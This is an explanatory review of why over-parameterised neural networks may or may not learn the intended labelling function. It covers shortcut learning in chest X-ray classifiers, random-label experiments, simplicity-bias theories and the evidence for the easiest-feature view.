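# Whether over-parameterised neural networks learn the intended labelling function

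## Why the training data does not settle which function is learned

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label that depends on the network's weights, a large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's labels match the ones people gave to a set of examples. A large network can match those examples with a great many different functions, and these can disagree on almost all other inputs. Researchers have argued for about a decade over which of these functions training tends to find, and how often it is the one intended by the people who collected the examples.

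In one well-documented case, a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays did not learn the intended function. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained the network on images from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen pneumonia image above a randomly chosen image without pneumonia (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana.

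The likely reason is that pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861. Knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank images from a single hospital, and there the same network's AUC was only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by building training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. With 5% pneumonia at both, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it was 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana.

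Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it got 99.95% of the NIH images right. Its heatmaps highlight the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but it did not need the token, since on average about 36 of 49 image regions were each enough to identify NIH with 95% certainty. Later papers often say the pneumonia network read the token, though nobody established which of these clues to the hospital it used. The experiment with the shifted pneumonia rates is better evidence that it used some of them.

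Networks trained on the NIH images still behave differently at another hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found that the networks still ranked images fairly well at Stanford, with an average AUC of 0.824 over eight findings, compared with 0.857 at NIH. But at the alarm threshold tuned on NIH data, the share of oedema cases that one network caught fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. They list site-specific shortcuts among the known causes of such losses, though a general shift in the network's scores could produce the same drop without any shortcut.

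### Four functions that fit the same two rows

A *labelling function* assigns a label to every possible input, including inputs that never appeared in training. The *intended function* is the one that the people who built the dataset wanted the network to learn. Much of the difficulty is that it is defined by what they wanted, not by the data. A *core feature* is a property of the input that the intended function uses, here the cloudy patches that pneumonia leaves on an image of the lungs. A *shortcut feature*, which many papers call a "spurious feature", predicts the label in the training data but plays no part in the intended function. Here it is whatever reveals which hospital the image came from. A *conflict example* is an input on which the core and shortcut features predict different labels, such as an image of clear lungs from Mount Sinai or cloudy lungs from NIH.

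Suppose each X-ray is described by two yes/no features: $x_1$ is 1 if the lungs are cloudy, and $x_2$ is 1 if the image comes from Mount Sinai. The training set contains only NIH images of clear lungs, (0,0), with label 0, and Mount Sinai images of cloudy lungs, (1,1), with label 1. Four labelling functions fit this training set perfectly.

| Function | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
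| First feature (lungs) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second feature (hospital) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND (both) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR (either) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding a million more copies of the two training rows would not rule out any of the four functions. Adding one conflict example, cloudy lungs at NIH, (1,0), with label 1, would rule out the hospital function and AND. The other conflict example, (0,1) with label 0, is also needed to rule out OR, which leaves only the intended function. Using a less flexible model does not help, because even a single artificial neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold, can express all four functions.

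The count generalises easily. With $d$ yes/no features there are $2^d$ possible inputs, and since a labelling function gives each of them a 0 or a 1, there are $2^{2^d}$ labelling functions. Every distinct labelled example fixes one entry. After $m$ of them, $2^d-m$ entries remain free, so

$$2^{\,2^d-m}$$

functions fit. In the small case that is $2^{4-2}=4$. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, worked with $d=7$ and $m=64$, which labels half of the 128 possible inputs and still leaves $2^{64}$ fitting functions, about $2\times10^{19}$. A learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than guessing on the other 64 inputs, because for each of those inputs exactly half of the fitting functions return 1.

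Each new labelled example halves the number of functions that fit the training data, but many remain. With 30 binary features there are about 1.07 billion possible inputs, so a million labelled examples would still leave more than a billion inputs unlabelled.

### Room for many fits

All this matters only if a network can express many of the fitting functions. An *over-parameterised* network can: it has enough adjustable weights to fit the training labels exactly, in many different ways. (The term is relative to the dataset. A network can be over-parameterised for fifty thousand photographs and far too small to store a large collection of text.)

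The smallest example is a model that scores an X-ray as $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ represents the lungs and $x_2$ the hospital. On (0,0) the score is 0 whatever the weights are. On (1,1) the score is $w_1+w_2$, which has to equal 1. This is one equation in two unknowns, so every point on the line $w_1+w_2=1$ is a perfect fit. The weights (1, 0) use only the lungs, (0, 1) only the hospital, and (½, ½) both equally. *How To Think About Overparameterized Models* describes the general case, in which matching $n$ examples with $k$ weights means solving $n$ equations in $k$ unknowns. When $k$ is much larger than $n$, the solutions typically form a surface of at least $k-n$ dimensions, so many different sets of weights fit the data equally well.

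Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and the point on the ridge where it stops depends on the starting weights. In the toy model, only the (1,1) example produces any error, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. Training from (0, 0) therefore stops at (½, ½), and training from (0.6, 0) stops at (0.8, 0.2). Both runs use the same data, but on the conflict example (1,0) the first model gives a score of 0.5, an exact tie, and the second gives 0.8.

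A network's *inductive bias* is whatever in its architecture, starting weights or training procedure favours some functions that fit the training data over others. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) distinguishes two forms: a restriction, when the model cannot express some functions, and a preference among the functions it can express. Classical learning theory relied mostly on restriction. If a model is too inflexible to fit arbitrary data, a good fit to the training data is evidence that it will do well on new data from the same source.

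### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how little restriction there is in a large network. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the label of each of its 50,000 training images with a random one. They then trained ordinary image networks on the result with the same training settings as before. Nothing in a picture now predicted its label, so a network could fit the data only by storing which label went with which picture. They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes. These are the results with regularisers (add-ons to training that discourage complicated fits) switched off:

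| Dataset and network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The small Inception network has 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for each training image. It took only modestly longer to fit the random labels than the true ones. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily as the share of random labels grew. Turning on two common regularisers raised CIFAR-10 test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so regularisation helps but cannot be the main reason the network generalises.

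A theorem in the same paper explains why fitting is easy. A network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can reproduce any labels on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that no two land on the same spot, which takes $d$ weights. It then gives each input a hidden unit that switches on just before that input's position, which takes $n$ thresholds. Each input along the line activates one more unit than the input before it, so one can set the $n$ output weights in order, using each to correct the remaining error on its input. For CIFAR-10 as Zhang and colleagues cropped it ($d=2{,}352$), the network needs 102,352 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the Inception network.

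Fitting random labels shows only that a network can memorise. To show that it could also fit the *true* labels and still fail on new images, one can combine the 50,000 training images, correctly labelled, with the 10,000 test images, deliberately mislabelled. By the theorem, 122,352 weights are enough to fit all 60,000. The resulting function fits the training set perfectly but gets every test image wrong. Standard training does not find this function, even though the network has enough capacity to represent it.

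Theorists still disagree about how to describe what determines the learned function, given that the training data do not. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that long-standing theory describes it well enough, as the result of combining a flexible class of functions with a soft preference for simpler ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions, and that no theorem yet connects the simplicity of one fitted function to its accuracy on new data.

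Researchers have since measured storage capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models on random data and found that GPT-type models store at most about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower figure, about 0.8 bits, for another family of transformers (the network design behind language models) trained on random labels, with capacity again growing roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes carry about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per weight in the small Inception network. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ, but it suggests that the random labels used only a small part of the Inception network's capacity.

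### Different weights, same function

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how many different functions fit its training data, because many weight settings express the same function. *Underspecification in Deep Learning* (Phuong, 2021) distinguishes this redundancy in the weights from the fact that many different functions fit a given training set. Only the choice between functions affects the network's predictions.

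Reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's outputs. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings. Rescaling can also preserve the outputs in networks built from ReLU units, which pass on their weighted input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. For example, doubling all the weights into such a unit, along with its threshold, and halving all the weights out of it leaves the outputs unchanged. Phuong and Lampert proved in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks* that, where layers never get wider from input to output, these are the only transformations of the weights that always preserve the function. Particular networks can have further redundancies, and *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four ways they arise. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks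 via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) uses the same redundancies to tighten estimates of how complex a class of networks is.

The redundancy may still matter indirectly. A random draw of weights is more likely to produce a function that many weight settings express than one that few express. One argument for a simplicity bias (an inductive bias towards functions that are simple by some stated measure) starts from this difference.

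### Why an ordinary test set cannot tell

The usual check on a trained network is a test set of examples held back at random from the same collection as the training data. This check rules out the useless function that gets every test image wrong, but it does not separate the lung function from the hospital function. Two functions can differ in accuracy only through the inputs on which they disagree. If conflict examples make up 5% of the data, the accuracies of the intended function and the pure shortcut therefore differ by at most five percentage points, and in the two-row example they are equal.

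In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear in either kind of position, so it had used position. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut. Restricting the network can therefore sometimes help, when the designer knows which shortcut to exclude.

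Performance on conflict examples separates the rival functions. The standard measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and shortcut feature in the test set. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, along with Waterbirds, a dataset that much of the later argument relies on. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds, so that the background usually matched the bird. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land and 184 show a landbird on water. A function that used only the background would label 95% of the training images correctly.

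*Standard training* uses gradient descent to minimise the average error on the training set. Trained this way, the network reached 97.3% average test accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

The Waterbirds network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had not learned to label by background alone. But it could have achieved the same training accuracy by labelling by background and memorising the 240 training images whose background doesn't match the bird. An over-parameterised network has ample capacity to do this. The 60% test accuracy suggests that the network learned something between this function and the intended one, and that it relies on the bird itself to a fair extent.

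Worst-group accuracy can only test for a shortcut that somebody has already thought of. Data from a new place will not always expose the shortcut either. For example, a collapsed lung is often treated with a chest drain, which is plainly visible on an X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without one. Hospitals everywhere use drains, so a network that relies on them could still work at a new hospital but fail on the untreated patients who most need the diagnosis.

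### Looking inside, and the four views

Accuracy on conflict examples measures only a network's outputs, while probing and pruning give evidence about its interior. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input, to test what information they contain. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), for instance, uses probes to predict an X-ray's hospital from the activations of a network whose own weights stay fixed. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network's answers depend on it. Experimenters measure that dependence, called *feature reliance*, by changing or removing the feature and observing the effect on the predictions. *Pruning* removes weights or units from a network; a *mask* lists which ones stay,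 and the *subnetwork* is what remains. If a network that fails on conflict examples contains a subnetwork that passes, then the full network's answers did not reveal everything training had produced.

There are four competing views about which of the functions that fit the training data a network will learn. On the simplicity view, networks tend to learn simple functions, and this leads them to the function that generalises because real data has simple structure. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) set out this view, and Mingard and colleagues developed it. On the easiest-feature view, networks use whichever features are easiest to extract and ignore the rest, so a network classifying chest X-rays may rely on a hospital marker instead of a cloudy lung. On the chance view, which of several equally good fits a network learns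 depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* describes networks that differed only in their random seed, performed equally well on the standard test and behaved differently elsewhere. On the fourth view, presented in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), networks often learn the core features well even when a shortcut dominates their answers. The shortcut dominates because the final layer gives it too much weight.

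The simplicity view and the easiest-feature view agree that training favours simple functions, but disagree about whether the intended function is one of them. The chance view differs from both on whether a second run with a new seed would learn the same function. The sharpest disagreement is about a network that has already failed on conflict examples. If the network never learned the core feature, it needs different training and probably different data. If it learned the feature but underuses it, a probe should find the feature, and a small change to the last layer might be enough.

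## The view that a bias towards simple functions finds the intended one

When an untrained network's weights are repeatedly drawn at random, some functions, meaning ways of labelling all the inputs of interest, come up more often than others because many weight settings express the same function. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and their colleagues found that the frequent functions are simple. They argue that trained networks largely keep this bias, which helps because real data tends to be simple too.

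### Drawing weights at random

The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with them. If the weights are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, such as a bell curve, each function $f$ has a probability $P(f)$ of being the one the network computes.

For a single artificial neuron, geometry gives these probabilities exactly. In the two-row X-ray example, $x_1$ stands for the lungs and $x_2$ for the hospital, and the neuron outputs 1 when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ is positive. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, about 15% of draws fit both rows. Of the draws that fit, 31.5% use only the lungs, 31.5% use only the hospital, 27.4% compute OR and 9.6% compute AND. Random weights therefore produce some fitting functions about three times as often as others. The lungs-only and hospital-only functions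 are equally likely because swapping $w_1$ and $w_2$ turns one into the other. In a real image the two features are not interchangeable, and any imbalance between them has to come from how complicated each one is to compute from the pixels.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* reports the experiment on a network with seven yes/no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible functions. In ten billion random draws, the $r$-th most common function had a probability close to $1/(88.7\,r)$, so the most common function came up about once in 89 draws. If all functions were equally likely, that many draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. If the same pattern holds for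 functions too rare to observe, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

Valle-Pérez and his co-authors needed a measure of complexity to check that the common functions were simple. The ideal measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the string, but no algorithm can compute it in general. As a stand-in, they used *Lempel-Ziv complexity*, which counts the phrases needed to build the string from left to right, where a phrase can copy anything that came earlier. The string 010101… needs only three phrases (a 0, a 1, and an instruction to keep copying), while a string of coin flips needs far more. The published measure rescales the count so that it is roughly in bits. All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Probability also correlated with other measures of complexity, including the size of the smallest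 logical formula for the function.

The theory behind this is a bound on how probable a function can be:

$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

Here $\tilde K(f)$ is the estimated complexity of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network but not on $f$. With $a=1$, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on the function's probability. The bound holds because any probable function has a short description. For example, a function with probability 1/1000 must be among the thousand most probable, so its position in a ranked list identifies it, and writing down that position takes about ten bits. A short program that describes the network can generate the list.

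This is only an upper bound, so it rules out common complex functions, but a simple function may still be rare. The paper points out that the bound does not show that a given network has a bias, only that any bias will take this form. The evidence for a bias comes from the experiments.

### How strong the bias has to be

There are very few simple functions and a huge number of complex ones. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so a bias towards simplicity can be enormous and still lose to the numbers. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the published version of the work on half-labelled Boolean functions, made this the centre of the argument. If $P(f)$ falls as $2^{-K}$, it exactly cancels the growth, and every level of complexity gets the same total probability. Suppose it falls only as $2^{-0.9K}$.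 A function of complexity 100 is then $2^{45}$ times less likely than one of complexity 50, but there are $2^{50}$ times as many of them, so together they are 32 times more likely. (Counting arguments about the goals that AI systems acquire turn on the same balance.)

Mingard and colleagues tested this by changing the strength of the bias. They varied the spread of the random starting weights in networks with tanh units, which squash their input smoothly into the range from −1 to 1. With a spread of 1, each level of complexity had almost the same total probability. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more likely than the average function, but most of the functions drawn were complex. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, the networks with the weaker bias did much worse on the other 64 when the target function was simple, and both kinds did badly when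 it was very complex. Widening the spread also raised test error on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

This is probably the best evidence for the simplicity view, because it changes the bias instead of only observing it. Widening the starting weights could also disrupt training in other ways. But Mingard and colleagues could predict the complexity of the trained functions fairly well from only the probabilities before training and how well functions of each complexity fit the data. That would be odd if disrupted training were the main cause.

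The same experiment shows that the bias is not a fixed property of neural networks. With ReLU units instead of tanh, widening the starting weights barely changed the bias. Paren (2026) reports in *Sometimes less is more* that Teney and colleagues traced the bias to components of the architecture, including the activation function (the rule, such as ReLU or tanh, that turns a unit's input into its output), connections that skip layers, and layers that rescale activations. In 2025 they designed activation functions that bias a network towards *complex* functions. So whoever chooses the architecture also chooses, usually without meaning to, which functions are likely.

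### Does gradient descent follow these probabilities?

Nobody trains a network by drawing weights at random. Suppose, though, that someone did, and kept the first draw that fit a training set $S$. The chance of ending up with a particular fitting function would be

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(S)$ is the total probability of all the functions that fit. This is Bayes' rule, with $P(f)$ as the prior. The training set removes the functions that don't fit, and the relative odds of the rest stay exactly as they were before training.

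A theorem connects $P(S)$ to accuracy. For $m$ training examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of examples, the average error $\epsilon$ of such a learner on new data satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

The more likely a random network is to produce the training labels, the lower the guaranteed maximum error. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* gives this bound for 10,000 images sorted into two groups. For a convolutional network, the bound was 13.4% on MNIST, where the actual error was 2.3%, and 48.5% on CIFAR-10, where the actual error was 32.0%. These bounds are loose, but classical bounds for networks of this size don't rule out any error rate. The 13.4% bound implies that a random network has a chance of around $10^{-600}$ of fitting all 10,000 MNIST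 labels. That is far too small for random sampling to work as a training method, but far larger than the $10^{-3010}$ chance of getting the labels by flipping coins.

The further claim is that gradient descent finds functions in roughly these proportions. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this by training a network a million times, from different random weights, to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. Each run used the same 10,000 images and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. They identified each resulting function by its labels on 100 test images, so about $1.3\times10^{30}$ functions were possible. For comparison with randomly drawn networks, they took a million samples from a Gaussian process, an approximation to a random network that is exact only when the layers are infinitely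 wide.

The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws. A few dozen functions made up 90% of each sample, and the two probabilities for a given function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Agreement was similar for other optimisers and for film reviews and images of clothing, although batch size and learning rate made small differences.

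That is a striking match, but in this experiment two functions count as the same if they agree on 100 test images from the same collection as the training images. The result is good evidence that the optimiser is not the main reason for ordinary test accuracy, but it is little evidence of which feature the network uses.

### Guess and check

The Gaussian process is only a stand-in for randomly drawn networks, so some researchers have drawn the networks directly. Their procedure, *guess and check*, draws complete sets of weights until one fits the training data. Given odds like those above, it can only work with very small training sets. According to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025), Chiang and colleagues found that networks obtained this way did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent, and that wider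 ones did better.

In an ordinary network, random draws rarely find weights that fit the training data but fail on new data. Chiang and colleagues attributed this to the "loss landscape", the way training error varies with the weights. Teney and colleagues disagree in *Neural Redshift* (2024). They still got this result after replacing the error measure, but not after replacing the network with an architecture built to have no simplicity bias. The architecture matters because most weight settings in an ordinary network express simple functions.

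Peleg and Hein replied that the optimiser matters too. They pointed to confounding factors in the original comparison. In their own experiments, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, most clearly in wide networks. Widening the network improved the results of gradient descent but not those of guess and check.

Alexander and colleagues proved that a gap of this kind can exist. They studied matrix factorisation, in which a simplified network must reconstruct a hidden table of numbers from a few measurements. The table is simple in that it has low rank, meaning that its rows are combinations of a small number of patterns. For a family of activation functions that includes tanh but not ReLU, guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the training data. Roughly, this is because each entry of the table in a very wide network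 is a sum of very many random terms, so the entries become nearly independent and fitting some of them gives no information about the others. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent does well in such cases. In the version without activation functions, by contrast, adding layers improves guess and check until its reconstruction is perfect.

For ReLU networks there is now a theorem on the other side. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a random choice among all the weight settings that fit $n$ examples, in a network of width $W$ and depth $D$. If a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can express the true function, the error of the random choice is, up to logarithmic factors, at most about

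$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}.$$

The proof embeds the small network in the large one in many slightly different ways. Together these copies take up far more of the space of weights than the settings that fit the data but generalise badly. Doubling the width of the large network roughly quadruples its number of weights but only doubles the bound. A similar guarantee holds when some of the labels are corrupted and the network must fit those as well.

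The two theorems don't conflict, even apart from the difference in activation functions. Madhow and Wang's bound grows with width, so for a fixed number of examples it guarantees nothing once the network is wide enough. They show that a good deal of generalisation needs no help from the optimiser, though Peleg and Hein's results suggest that the optimiser does help somewhat in real training. Madhow and Wang's bound also applies only to error on inputs from the same source as the training data, so, like an ordinary test set, it does not separate the lung function from the hospital function.

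### Paying for rules in bits

A newer version of the simplicity view predicts when a network will move from one rule to another. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as sending the training labels to someone who already has the inputs, in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule and then corrects its mistakes:

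$$\text{total cost}=\underbrace{L(p)}_{\text{bits for the rule}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)}_{\text{bits for the corrections}}$$

where $p(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the rule $p$ gives to the correct label of example $i$. The first cost is paid once, and the second grows with the number of examples $N$.

Suppose a shortcut costs 20 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time. Correcting it takes

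$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx0.47$$

bits per example. An exact core rule costs 200 bits and needs no corrections. The core rule is 180 bits dearer at the start, so it becomes cheaper once $0.47N$ exceeds 180, after about 384 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, the changeover comes at about 2,230 examples. And if the shortcut is always right in training, it needs no corrections either, and no amount of data makes the core rule win.

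The same calculation for Waterbirds, where the background is misleading in 240 of the 4,795 training images, gives about 1,370 bits of corrections. On this account, a network should use the bird instead of the background if the rule for recognising birds takes less than 1,370 bits more to describe than the rule for recognising backgrounds. Pretraining helps, as Marty and colleagues note, because a network that has already learned part of the bird rule from other images needs fewer additional bits for the rest.

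More data can also move a network away from the intended rule. Suppose errors in the labels make the core rule right only 95% of the time, while a 2,000-bit rule that also uses detailed cues to the hospital predicts every label, including the wrong ones. The core rule, together with corrections for its errors, now gives the shortest description of the labels only between about 990 and 6,300 examples. With fewer examples the 20-bit shortcut gives a shorter one, and with more the 2,000-bit rule does.

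Marty and colleagues looked for both changeovers in networks trained to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than five. Each image also carried a colour (an easy but less reliable clue) and a watermark (a reliable clue that required memorising many patterns). They estimated the dataset sizes at which one rule should begin to compress the data better than another, then trained networks on datasets of different sizes. The predicted and observed changeover points had a correlation of 0.976 across their settings. However, the networks shifted gradually, while an ideal compressor would switch all at once.

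To estimate $L(p)$, the researchers trained a network on data in which only one feature predicted the label, and added up its excess error on new examples until it had learned the feature. A "simple" rule is thus one that a network learns from few examples. This is a sensible way to estimate description length, but it brings the theory close to the easiest-feature view, since both then predict that the network uses whatever it can learn quickly. The compression account also predicts how much more reliable a harder rule must be for the network to use it, and on these digits that prediction was about right.

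### From simple to intended

But being simple doesn't make a function the intended one, since measures of complexity don't depend on what people wanted. For hard problems, the intended function may not even be simple. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that evolution took millions of years to solve problems such as vision, and engineers have struggled with them for decades, so a trivial solution probably doesn't exist. If a very small network does well on such a problem, it is probably using a shortcut in the data. The paper therefore uses a deliberately small network to detect shortcuts.

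A bias towards simple functions can lead a network to learn a function simpler than the intended one, even when no shortcut has been planted in the data. In the Boolean experiments of Mingard and colleagues, the networks with the stronger bias most often learned a function simpler than the target. They were trained on half of the inputs, and a simpler function fitted that half.

The measure of simplicity also matters, because a bias towards short programs and a bias towards low *sensitivity* can favour different functions. Sensitivity, another common measure of complexity, is the average number of single-bit changes to an input that alter the output. The *parity* function outputs whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd. A programmer can write it in one line, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. But flipping any one of those bits always changes the output, so its sensitivity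 is as high as possible for a function of those bits. Parity over many bits is hard to learn with gradient descent.

Paren used parity to build features of adjustable difficulty, and some of the results favour the simplicity view. With a 16-bit feature that depends on half its bits, both a transformer and a plain layered network learned the exact rule from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible inputs, although they could have memorised those examples.

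The outcome changed when Paren added easier features. Each dataset now had five easy features that each matched the label 60% of the time and one harder feature that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted the training set almost perfectly, but they struggled to learn the perfect feature once it was ten bits long, or fourteen when the easy features were only two bits each. Unlimited fresh data helped the plain network, but the transformer often did worse. These results fit poorly with the compression account. If the easy features err independently, a majority vote of all five is right only about 68% of the time, so with enough data the perfect rule compresses the labels far better.

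Part of the explanation may be slow training rather than a lasting bias. In a related test with one 18-bit feature and 80,000 examples, the transformer got 50.6% of its *training* labels right after 10,000 steps, and 100% of both training and test labels after 100,000. The compression account identifies the simplest rule, but not whether gradient descent reaches it in the time available. The comparison between architectures is also rough, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings. However, in Paren's tests the transformer handled noisy labels better and complicated features worse, which fits a stronger bias towards simplicity.

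Noise in the inputs can make that bias favour the wrong rule. Suppose the true label is 1 only when three yes/no inputs are all 1, and a quarter of the input bits are flipped. When all three observed bits are 1, the chance that the originals were all 1 is only $0.75^3$, or 42%. The best guess from the noisy inputs is therefore always 0, a rule with no sensitivity to its inputs. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied 3,200 random functions of five to eight relevant bits under this kind of noise. Transformers generally failed to learn the true function, although their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible. Majority votes among an odd number of bits were exceptions, as was parity. For these functions, the best rule on noisy inputs is the true rule, and transformers learned them more reliably than LSTMs, an older kind of network with a weaker simplicity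 bias.

A simplicity bias isn't needed to explain most of those failures, because the simpler rule predicted the noisy data better. To isolate the bias, Peters and colleagues built a function with a much simpler alternative that did almost as well on the noisy data. The transformers converged on the simpler function. They could learn the true function when Peters and colleagues added to the training objective a penalty for low sensitivity, but only within a narrow range of penalty strengths. One would also have to know already that the simpler rule is wrong to think of adding the penalty.

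## The view that networks use the easiest feature and ignore the rest

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that when several features predict the label equally well, a large network can use the simplest one and ignore the others. They argue that the preference for simple functions can be strong enough to do harm.

### Straight and broken boundaries

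To test this, they ranked features by the simplicity of the decision boundary, the border between inputs with different labels. They counted the smallest number of straight pieces the boundary needs to reach the best accuracy that the feature allows. If the feature is a single number, each piece is a cut in the number line. In their *linear* feature, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so one cut at zero separates them. In a *k-slab* feature, the two classes alternate in $k$ separate bands, so a 5-slab feature needs four cuts and a 7-slab feature needs six. The measure is exact for features like these, though Paren points out that it is hard to apply outside toy datasets.

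Most of the synthetic datasets have 50 features. One combines a linear feature with 49 5-slab features, and another combines one 5-slab feature with 49 7-slab features. Any single feature is enough to label every example correctly. The networks can also learn the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the simplest feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy.

### The randomisation test

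After training a network on the full data, Shah and colleagues shuffled one feature across the test examples, so that each example took that feature's value from another example chosen at random and kept everything else. The shuffled feature has the same range of values as before but is no longer related to the label. If the predictions become no better than guessing, the network depended on that feature, and if nothing changes, the network ignored it. The AUC in these tests is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is slightly different from the measure used for the X-ray networks, but 0.5 still means guessing and 1 still means perfect.

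Shuffling the simplest feature cut the AUC to 0.5, while shuffling all the others at once left it at 1.0. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Even the raw scores hardly changed when the complex features did, so the networks were not using those features to adjust their confidence. Increasing the number of complex features made no difference. A network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the simple feature when there were 249 complex ones.

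Shah and colleagues found the same thing with images. They joined MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs, always putting a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on these pairs, and shuffling the photographs had no effect on their predictions. One of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

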